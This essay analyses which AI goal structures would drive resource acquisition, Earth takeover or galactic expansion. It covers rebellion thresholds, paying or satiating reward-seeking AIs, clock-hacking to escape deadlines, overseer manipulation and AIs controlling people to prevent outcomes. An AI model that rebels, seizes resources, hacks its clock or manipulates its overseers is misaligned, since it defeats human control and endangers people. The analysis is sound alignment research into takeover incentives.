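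Even if all six assumptions hold, they imply only that the AI would take control of the Earth. The argument for acquiring other galaxies also requires that their energy would make the camera safer. Cohen says the AI would build a comet defence to raise its chance of maximum reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Everything else in the universe could then raise that chance by at most 10⁻⁷. Discussing an AI that might take its own computer apart, Cohen also remarks that once the AI is within 10⁻¹⁰ of certain that it will get its reward, doing things nobody has done before becomes less attractive, because something might go wrong. Launching the first self-copying probe seems to be a similar gamble.

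Designers could deliberately strengthen that reluctance. Cohen and Hutter have worked on a pessimistic agent, which considers many models of the world that fit its experience and judges each action by the worst of them. For any sufficiently novel action, some model predicts a low reward, so the agent would probably never send a probe.

### Giving a reward-seeker what it wants

An AI may not need to build defenses around its reward if people can supply it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by Mallen (2026), proposes that developers satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources, as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. It compares these preferences to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but can drive almost anyone to steal if they have no other way to eat.

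In its main example, an AI called Alex wants developers to compute a training update with a reward of 1, and doesn't care whether they use the updated model. Alex wouldn't exchange a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of a reward of 0. The developers therefore give it a 1 after every task, plus a small bonus for good work. If Alex has no other unintended preferences, it should rebel only if its chance of success is more than 0.99 times the probability it assigns to developers continuing to give it these rewards. If that probability is 90%, the threshold is about 89%.

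This could work for an AI that wants a high score on each task and nothing afterwards. Cohen's AI wants its reward to stay at 1 forever, so it can rely on a promise from people only as far as they are able to keep it forever, and it may trust its own defences more. An AI that wants the largest possible number could never be satisfied. Redwood Research also considers a desire for reward hard to satisfy if the AI wants reward as a means to long-term power.

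Developers also have to find out what an AI wants. When Mallen tried the procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. Redwood Research accepts that vastly superhuman systems would still be at high risk of taking control, no matter what developers gave them.

### What counts as "me"

The discussion so far has treated the AI as a single machine, but a company can run many instances at once from one set of weights, the numbers that training produces. Bostrom notes that software agents could copy themselves exactly, swap memories and change bodies. He suggests that it might be better to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories.

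Forethought distinguishes two attitudes an AI instance could have toward other instances. An instance with equal caring is indifferent between getting $5 itself and having it go to another instance, while one with zero caring places no value on another instance's $5. Forethought's scheme for paying AIs not to rebel would be much cheaper under equal caring, because paying one instance 10 cents a day would satisfy them all. Under zero caring, each instance would need its own 10 cents. Forethought recommends paying every instance, to be safe in either case.

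Equal caring can have the opposite effect with galaxies. Suppose an AI wants to maximize the total reward that all its copies receive, and each copy can get at most 1 per second. At a gigawatt per copy, the Milky Way's starlight could power about 4 × 10²⁸ copies. Another galaxy could power about as many again, so the total reward grows linearly with the number of galaxies even though each copy's reward is capped. If the AI cares only about its own instance, the other copies add nothing directly.

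The two results differ because the AI's utility in Forethought's example levels off as the total money held by its instances grows. In the second example, the limit applies to each copy separately, so the AI can get around it by making more copies.

Like an instance that cares equally about every copy's reward, one that cares only slightly about the other copies can have strong reason to acquire resources to run more of them. If it gives each other copy's reward only 10⁻²⁰ times the weight of its own, a galaxy of copies would still be worth 400 million times as much to it as its own reward. The weight has to be zero or extraordinarily small to remove this reason.

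An AI could also care equally about every existing copy of itself without wanting more of them, for instance if it wants its copies' average reward to be high. Or it might want at least one copy to survive, in which case extra copies serve as backups. If each galaxy had an independent one-in-a-million chance of losing all its copies, ten galaxies would reduce the chance of losing every copy to one in 10⁶⁰. The main remaining risk would be a danger that could strike every galaxy at once, and an eleventh galaxy would do little to reduce it.

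Distance affects these goals differently from a goal about the Earth. A galaxy too far away to send anything home is useless to an AI that cares only about this instance of itself. To an AI that counts every copy, that galaxy is as useful as any other, so all 20 billion galaxies are worth having, rather than only the 2 billion close enough to send something home.

The AI that cares only about this instance also has a problem with self-copying probes. If it sends out exact copies of itself, each copy will take "me" to mean itself and want the resources it finds for its own reward, which makes it a rival to the original. The AI could instead give its probes a goal that names the original machine, but then it would have to trust that goal to stay unchanged through billions of years of copying.

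### Deadlines

Limiting a goal in time can restrict it as much as limiting it to the agent itself. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that short time horizons make long-term investments in infrastructure less valuable than working directly on the problem. The speed of light also sets an exact limit on how far away useful resources can be. If a goal counts only what happens in the next D years, the agent can't reach anything more than D light years away in time for it to count. If results also have to get back to Earth, the limit is D/2 light years.

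With a deadline of a million years, an AI could reach every star in the Milky Way but not Andromeda. With a billion years, it could reach about 3.5 million galaxies, assuming average density, or about 440,000 if the results had to get back in time. Probes to the furthest of these would arrive with no time left to make anything. Even a billion-year deadline therefore rules out nearly all of the reachable universe.

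A deadline limits an AI's reasons to acquire resources only if the AI can't move it. Cohen imagines an AI that wants as much reward as possible in the next hour but could break the clock in an hour and a half, so that the signal to stop never arrives. How short the deadline must be therefore depends on how long it takes to break the clock. If the goal lasts until the clock shows that the hour is over, stopping the clock means the goal never expires, and the AI has the same reasons to want galaxies as an AI with no deadline. Salamon describes an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape, which would take several seconds. But it might hack its clock, and if its designers gave it a more robust notion of time, it might spend all its time trying to invent a time machine.

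Cohen's own proposal combines a deadline with a locked room. A person sits inside with the AI, asks it questions and rewards its answers, and the AI cares only about reward it receives before the door opens. It may learn from earlier sessions without caring about reward in later ones. Such an AI might flatter or manipulate the person, but it would gain nothing from what happened outside afterwards, including any acquisition of resources in space.

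An AI that only ever cares about the next hour would never launch a probe either. Having galaxies might be useful to it in a hundred million years, but launching a probe would never improve the hour that follows. Redwood Research warns, however, that short-sighted preferences might be unstable and turn into longer-term ones while an AI is in use.

### Discounting the future

A discount rate reduces the value of later events gradually instead of cutting them off. With exponential discounting at rate r, something t years away is worth e^(−rt) times as much as the same thing now. An endless stream of reward then has a finite total, which at 1% a year equals about 100 years of undiscounted reward.

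Bostrom argues that an agent like this would never stop expanding, even though its resources can grow at most with the cube of time while the discount grows exponentially. His reason is that the same discount applies to the resources it uses to expand. The gains from a probe launched 100 million years from now are worth almost nothing today, but so are the resources the probe uses up. The two values shrink together, "modulo a constant factor".

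To see what that factor does, suppose a launch t years from now costs c, the trip takes T years, and the gain on arrival is G. The launch is worth

e^(−rt) × (G × e^(−rT) − c)

The launch date appears only in the first term, which is always positive. So Bostrom is right that if a trip is worth making now, an identical trip is worth making at any later date. Whether it is worth making at all depends on the bracket, where the gain is multiplied by the constant factor e^(−rT) because it comes T years after the cost.

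For Andromeda, T is about 2.5 million years. At 1% a year, the factor is e^(−25,000), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁵⁷. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, sending forty one-kilogram probes at 99% of light speed would use sunlight equivalent to roughly 1.5 tonnes of matter. A large galaxy's stars contain about 10³⁸ times as much matter, but that return would have to be more than 10¹⁰⁸¹⁹ times larger to make the trip worthwhile.

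| Discount rate per year | Value left after 4.3 years, the trip to the nearest star | Value left after 2.5 million years, the trip to Andromeda | Longest trip worth making for a return of 10³⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁵⁷⁴ | about 880 years |
| 1% | 96% | 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁵⁷ | about 8,800 years |
| 0.01% | 99.96% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹ | about 880,000 years |
| 0.001% | 99.996% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 8.8 million years |
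| 0.0001% | 99.9996% | 8% | about 88 million years |

Andromeda becomes worthwhile at a rate below about 0.0035% a year. Cheaper probes hardly change this. If the launch used up a single hydrogen atom, the rate would still have to be below about 0.0063%. (These figures assume that the AI values matter linearly and has some present use for what it launches. If the launch took nothing it wanted, any gain would still be enough.)

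Discounting at 1% a year takes only 4% off the gain from a trip to the nearest star. Colonists there would face the same choice about the next star, and would reach the same answer each time. The AI could therefore spread across the whole Milky Way in short hops, even though the stars on the far side are worth practically nothing when judged at the first launch. The limit is the longest gap it has to cross in a single trip. Even the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbour of the Milky Way about 160,000 light years away, is far beyond the reach of an 8,800-year trip. Unless stray stars between the galaxies provided enough stopping places, expansion would end near the edge of the Milky Way.

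So Bostrom's reply works for expansion within a galaxy, but it works for expansion between galaxies only if the agent has a very low discount rate. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom accepts that a very high discount rate could discourage an agent from developing a technology, and 1% is very high for expansion between galaxies.

An AI that discounts future value at 1% a year would also have reason to start expanding soon. If stars were evenly spread and its frontier moved at close to light speed, 99.7% of the discounted value of expanding would come from the first thousand years. Each year of delay would reduce the value of the whole project by 1%, while an AI that doesn't discount would lose one part in 5 billion.

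The risk of being destroyed can have the same effect as a discount rate. Suppose an AI cares only about reward that its current instance receives, and expects a 1% chance each year of being destroyed. A reward that arrives after a 5-million-year round trip to Andromeda is worth e^(−50,000) as much to it as the same reward now. The AI would first have to use resources closer to home to make itself far safer. The risk matters less to an AI that also values reward received by its copies, because a copy could survive to receive it.

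Hyperbolic discounting reduces the value of distant galaxies much less than exponential discounting does. It multiplies the value of something t years away by 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then very slowly. With k at 1% a year, a galaxy that takes 2.5 million years to reach keeps about 1/25,000 of its value. With a return of 10³⁸, the trip is still clearly worthwhile, and even a trip of 10 billion years would be.

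But hyperbolic discounters tend to change their minds. Suppose an AI values a galaxy at only 20,000 times the resources a launch would use, perhaps because its utility has nearly levelled off. Launching now isn't worthwhile, because after discounting, the galaxy is worth only 0.8 times the resources used. Launching in 10 million years looks excellent, because from today's point of view the delay makes those resources count 100,000 times less and the galaxy only five times less. But once the 10 million years have passed, the AI faces the original choice and delays again. It could keep planning to settle Andromeda without ever sending a probe, unless it found a way to commit its later self to the launch.

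## Goals with several parts, goals of prevention and goals of restraint

People want many things at once, and an AI might too. The simplest way to write such a goal as a utility function is a weighted sum, which scores each part of the goal separately, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. For example, an AI with g galaxies might have the utility

u = 0.999 × (1 − e^(−g)) + 0.001 × (g/20 billion)

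Nearly all the weight is on a satiable part, which a few galaxies almost fulfil. The remaining thousandth is on a linear part.

| Galaxies the AI already has | Marginal value from the satiable part | Marginal value from the linear part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 31 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

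Beyond about 31 galaxies, the linear part gives the AI more reason to acquire another than the satiable part does, and beyond 50 it gives practically all of the reason. The linear part's weight hardly affects the first threshold. Lowering the weight from 0.001 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would raise that threshold from about 31 galaxies to 254.

In any weighted sum, the part whose marginal value falls slowest eventually matters most, but the reachable galaxies may run out before that happens. If we replaced the satiable part with a logarithmic one, scaled so that all 20 billion galaxies still bring it to 1, the linear part would gain more from each extra galaxy only beyond about 840 billion galaxies. The last reachable galaxy would still add about 42 times as much to the logarithmic part as to the linear one.

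### One insatiable part

Yudkowsky and Soares use this reasoning in *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but few people keep an ever-growing stock of oxygen at home. A wish to improve the world is much harder to satisfy, and someone who has both desires is insatiable overall. They argue that an AI with many preferences, all satisfied but one, would likewise prefer to use the rest of the universe to satisfy that one. The AI could also want to use those resources because it doubts that it has succeeded or wants to defend something forever.

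They also argue that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one will be hard to satisfy. If each preference had an independent 1% chance of being insatiable, an AI with a hundred preferences would have a 63% chance of having at least one insatiable preference. But a messy goal could also include preferences against expansion. If the AI in the table also lost 10⁻¹³ units of utility for every galaxy it took, it would stop at about 31 galaxies.

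The argument is also a better guide to what an AI would take without risk than to what risks it would accept. With 31 galaxies, this AI already has 99.9% of its maximum utility. It would take the other 19,999,999,969 if it could do so safely, but not if the attempt carried more than a 0.1% chance of losing everything. If it thought it had a 50% chance of seizing the whole universe, it would cooperate instead in return for a guaranteed 0.7 galaxies.

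For cases where taking more is easy, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people destroy chimpanzee habitat even though they have plenty of land elsewhere, because they can use both. According to the supplement, the book makes the same point about AI, which doesn't have to choose between the Earth's resources and those of the rest of the universe.

Redwood Research notes that satisfying an AI's preferences has a related drawback when those preferences take few resources to satisfy, because more ambitious misaligned goals might then become its main motive. In the example, an AI that received 31 galaxies would afterwards do almost everything for the linear part of its goal. It would also have much more to lose, so the gift could still make it safer to deal with.

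The same argument applies to people. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers a future in which those who decide how society uses its resources are millions or billions of times richer than we are. If their selfish wants level off quickly and their altruistic ones slowly, they could eventually spend nearly everything on doing good, even if they care about it only weakly. Some people who write about AI expect this of themselves, and predict that a small part of the universe would satisfy their selfish desires and leave the rest for other minds.

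Forethought agrees that most resources would go to the preferences whose returns diminish slowest, but doubts that these would be altruistic. Someone might want twice as many blissful copies of themselves, ever more shrines to their own image, or galaxies as collector's items. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that would earn them about $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year. This is only weak evidence about how people who own galaxies would behave, but it doesn't suggest that selfish wants run out soon.

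### When the parts are not added together

An AI whose goal is a weighted sum of several parts won't necessarily divide its resources in proportion to the weights. If it had two linear parts, and a galaxy could serve only one of them, it would devote every galaxy to whichever part added more to the sum per galaxy. A part with a small weight gets something only if its first galaxies add more to the sum than they would elsewhere. For instance, suppose a satiable part has a weight of one in a million and a linear part has the rest. If one galaxy brought the satiable part 63% of the way to its ceiling, that part would get about ten galaxies.

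In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". If it spent a millionth of the universe on that preference, people would have 20,000 galaxies. They doubt it would turn out so well, because preferences affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove its parasites and disease-carrying mosquitoes, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might edit them to suit its other preferences. So even if an AI devotes resources to a small preference, its large preferences may affect how it uses them.

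Some goals rank their parts in strict priority instead of adding them up. An AI with such a goal ranks its options by the first priority and uses the second only to break ties. No single utility function can represent this, because no amount of the second thing makes up for the smallest loss of the first. Suppose the AI's first priority is the chance that 32 paperclips survive, and its second is to have as many staples as possible. If expanding would reduce that chance by one part in 10³⁰, the AI would not expand, even though it would give up 20 billion galaxies of staples. It would expand if it instead maximized a weighted sum that gave staples a thousandth of the weight.

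If expansion instead made the paperclips safer by one part in 10³⁰, the AI with strict priorities would expand, and would use each galaxy to protect the paperclips for as long as that helped at all. The linear wish for staples has no effect in either case. It would have an effect if the AI rounded probabilities to 16 digits, because the AI would then treat the options as tied in both cases. It would also have an effect if the first priority were only to reach some threshold, such as a 99.9% chance that the paperclips survive. Once the paperclips were that safe, the AI would choose whatever gave it the most staples.

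A goal's overall score can also be the product of the scores on its parts. Forethought suggests that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, in which case a future could do well on average across the factors and still fall far short of the best. For example, a future that scored 80% on each of ten factors would have only about 11% of the maximum value.

Suppose an AI wants to maximize its number of galaxies multiplied by a score from 0 to 1 for how well people on Earth are doing. As long as the score is above zero and stays the same, each galaxy adds an equal amount, so the cap on the score doesn't stop the AI from expanding. But a score of zero would make all its galaxies worthless, and the more galaxies it has, the smaller the fall in the score it would accept to gain another. With one galaxy, it would let the score fall by up to half to get a second. With 10 billion,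 it would accept a fall of no more than about one part in 10 billion to get one more.

If an AI wants matched sets, the part that runs out first limits how many it can make. Suppose each set is one paperclip and one kilogram of rock from the Earth. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and the AI could make that many paperclips from less than a trillionth of a galaxy. Further galaxies would have no direct value to the AI, even though it has no limit on how many sets it wants.

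### Dividing the universe

Two agents with different goals can divide resources much as a single agent divides them between the parts of its goal. Forethought gives the example of a society in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies, and each would get nearly the best future it could hope for.

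The same trade could work between AIs. Suppose a satiable AI and a linear AI each have a 50% chance of winning a war for 20 billion galaxies, and the loser would get nothing. If one galaxy brings the satiable AI 63% of the way to its ceiling, it would accept any guaranteed share above 0.69 galaxies. The linear AI would want at least 10 billion. They could agree to give the satiable AI 30 galaxies and the linear AI the other 19,999,999,970, which would leave both with almost everything they wanted. Two linear AIs would each want at least 10 billion, so neither could gain from a deal without the other losing, unless fighting destroyed something.

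Forethought thinks large gains between linear views are generally unlikely. An exception would be a use of resources that both sides valued highly. For example, if one side wanted bliss and the other wisdom, both could value a society of beings who are blissful and wise. Similar goals don't guarantee this kind of overlap. Two people who care about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

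Timing can also matter because, as Forethought points out, people whose wants level off at first and then become linear might be easy to satisfy while they are poor and much harder to satisfy once they are rich. The AI with the weighted sum is like this. If it has nothing, an offer of 31 galaxies would give it 99.9% of the utility it could ever get. If it already has 31, another 31 would add almost nothing, and it would want something in return for every galaxy it gave up.

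Among many agents, as among many preferences, a single insatiable one might be enough to claim whatever the others leave. An agreement with one satiable AI therefore doesn't mean that most galaxies will stay empty. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Similarly, some people stop working after earning a million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, keep going.

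Agents can also bet on how much there is to divide. Suppose a logarithmic AI and a linear AI are each entitled to half of the universe, which is equally likely to contain 20 billion usable galaxies or 10³⁰. They agree that the logarithmic AI will get everything if the universe is small, and that the linear AI will get an extra thousandth of the total if it is large.

Both AIs should accept the bet. The logarithmic AI gains 0.69 units of utility if the universe is small and loses only 0.002 if it is large. The linear AI gives up 10 billion galaxies if the universe is small, which leaves it with nothing, but gains an extra 10²⁷ galaxies if the universe is large.

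*Beyond Astronomical Waste* discusses a puzzle about bets like this. A total utilitarian might reason that it should once have traded its influence in a universe like ours for more influence in a much larger one, and should therefore act as though it had. The same reasoning could apply to the total utilitarian part of a person's mixed moral outlook. The essay grants that a total utilitarian may reject this argument. An agent that made no such bet, and now knows that its universe is small, would not advance its own goal by giving up its influence there.

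Negotiation can leave one side worse off. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can extract resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals. Even if Bob gives in and no animal suffers, he may wish Alice had never existed. Agents that badly want to prevent something are especially vulnerable to such threats.

### Preventing something everywhere

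Suppose an AI's only goal is that there should be no red paperclips anywhere. It doesn't need to make anything, so it has no use for a galaxy as material. But if someone else might use the galaxy to make red paperclips, the AI has a reason to get there first.

How much an AI gains by denying others a galaxy depends on whether it wants as few red paperclips as possible or only wants there to be none. Suppose each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies has an independent one in a billion chance of someone turning it into 10⁴⁰ red paperclips. If the AI wants as few as possible, each galaxy it denies others prevents 10³¹ red paperclips on average, from the first galaxy to the last, so its goal is linear in the number of galaxies.

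An AI that wants none at all has to succeed everywhere.

| Galaxies the AI has made safe | Chance that nobody makes any red paperclips | Increase in that chance from one more galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in 1 billion | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10 billion | 0.0045% | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 19 billion | 37% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All but one | 99.9999999% | 10⁻⁹ |

The last billion galaxies provide 63% of the benefit. So an AI whose utility is bounded above by 1 can still value each galaxy it can reach more than the one before, which makes its goal far from satiable.

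The AI's reason to keep guarding also depends on what "anywhere" means. If it includes galaxies the AI can never reach, and red paperclips already exist in one of them, the AI has failed whatever it does and no longer has a reason to guard anything. The AI whose goal depends on the number of red paperclips would carry on as before.

An AI that wants to prevent something doesn't always need to guard other galaxies. If the only likely makers of red paperclips are on Earth, stopping their probes from leaving would protect all 20 billion galaxies. The AI's own probes might also malfunction and make red paperclips, so it should occupy a galaxy only if its probes are less likely to do this than whoever would otherwise get there. In a universe with no other life, sending no probes would be safest.

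Forethought's AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones has a goal of prevention alongside an ordinary one. Forethought's argument that a small payment would keep it from rebelling depends on the difference between preventing a catastrophe and mitigating it. If the catastrophe is large enough, the payment has to exceed

(1/α) × ln(m/(r − c))

where α is the AI's coefficient of risk aversion, r is the chance of catastrophe if it rebels, c is the chance of an unmitigated catastrophe if it cooperates, and m is the chance of a mitigated one if it cooperates. In the earlier example, r is 10%, c is 9.8% and m is 10.2%. With α at 0.01, the AI would want about $393, the same as without the catastrophe.

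This works because each dollar lets the AI make one more blue paperclip or prevent one red one, and both improve its score equally. If the AI cared only about whether any red paperclips existed, preventing 394 out of 2,000 would achieve nothing. It would then rebel, because rebellion would give it a 90% chance of success and cooperation an 80% chance.

A reader of the proposal asked what would happen if the AI suspected that hostile aliens loved red paperclips and would not negotiate. Since red paperclips are exponentially bad for the AI, the reader argued, resources for fighting the aliens might be exponentially valuable. One author replied that returns would still diminish. The first dollar spent destroying red paperclips helps most, because that is when there are the most of them, and each later dollar helps a little less.

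The reader accepted this but raised the case of a war in which the winner takes everything. Resources would then be almost useless until the AI had nearly enough to win, and extremely valuable around that point. The author agreed that this would follow if winning were the only way to reduce the harm, but thought that unlikely. Even a fairly small chance that resources could reduce the harm in some other way would make the AI risk-averse again.

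An AI with diminishing returns can still have a great deal of reason to expand. Suppose the AI has the same kind of utility function measured in galaxies, with a scale of one galaxy, and aliens have made a hundred galaxies' worth of red paperclips. The AI's first galaxy is then worth about 3 × 10⁴³ times as much as it would be without the aliens, and the value of each additional galaxy doesn't fall to what the first would have been worth without them until the 101st. Like any other background, the aliens' paperclips don't change which gambles an AI with no other goal would accept. But if the satiable part of the earlier weighted sum worked this way, it would outweigh the linear part up to about 131 galaxies instead of 31.

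The same reader worried that an adversary could threaten to launch red paperclips into space unless the AI helped it take over the world. The author replied that the AI would probably do better to report the threat, since its developers could watch the AI more closely than the adversary could, and could reward it for reporting. That may be a good answer while people supervise the AI, but an AI without supervisors might prefer to make sure that nobody else ever controlled enough resources to threaten it, and a single galaxy would provide more than enough.

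### Leaving the universe alone

Bostrom's critics have suggested goals that would give an AI a reason not to expand, such as keeping nature unspoiled or using few resources. Whether these goals prevent expansion depends on whether they concern the AI's own actions or outcomes in the world.

If an AI's goal is "I leave other galaxies untouched", it can succeed by staying in its own galaxy, and it has no reason to interfere if somebody else dismantles the others. If its goal is "other galaxies stay untouched", it fails if anybody dismantles them, so it may want to send patrols.

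A patrol would disturb the galaxy it protected, but perhaps not much. The stars of a large galaxy contain about 10³⁸ tonnes of matter, so a station built from a billion tonnes of local rock would use about one part in 10²⁹. If the AI measured disturbance by mass, the station would be worthwhile even with only a one in 10²⁸ chance of saving the galaxy. An AI with this goal might therefore visit nearly as many galaxies as one whose goal was to make paperclips, though it would leave almost all of each galaxy undisturbed.

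If the AI thought that any visit would spoil a galaxy, it could not patrol inside the galaxy without spoiling it. The AI might guard the approaches instead, or try to stop anyone from leaving the Earth. Keeping everyone on Earth would require very little expansion but could require a great deal of control over people.

The goal of using few resources divides in the same way. An AI that wants to use little energy itself could run one efficient computer and stop there. But an AI that wants as little energy as possible to go to waste would have reason to expand, because nearly all the light of the Milky Way disappears into empty space, and the energy that one computer uses is negligible beside it. The AI could prevent far more waste by sending probes to put out stars, and there would be more energy to save in every galaxy.

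Making an AI lazy does not guarantee that little gets done. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the example of a very lazy person who has the chance to build a hard-working servant and might well take it. A satisficer might likewise build a maximiser to do its work.

Self-copying probes are this kind of servant. The AI with the weighted sum would gain 0.001 units of utility from everything beyond its first 31 galaxies, so laziness would keep it from claiming the rest only if the effort of launching the first few probes lowered its utility by more than 0.001 units.

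Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could produce a superintelligence that stays lazy, because they think "push on reality in this direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder". They call their argument about satisfied and unsatisfied preferences a simplification of this deeper reason. Their claim is about which goals AIs are likely to have. Even if they are right, an AI that did want little to happen would still have a reason not to build the servant.

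Restraint might also be only one part of an AI's goal. If the AI disliked each disturbed galaxy equally, and by more than it gained from using one, it would leave them all alone. If it just wanted some wilderness, its restraint could be much more limited. Suppose it gains 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ units of utility from each galaxy it uses, as in the earlier example, and 0.01 × (1 − e^(−w)) units from leaving w galaxies wild. It would set aside about 26 of the 20 billion galaxies and use the rest, even though wilderness is worth up to ten times as much to it as using all of them.
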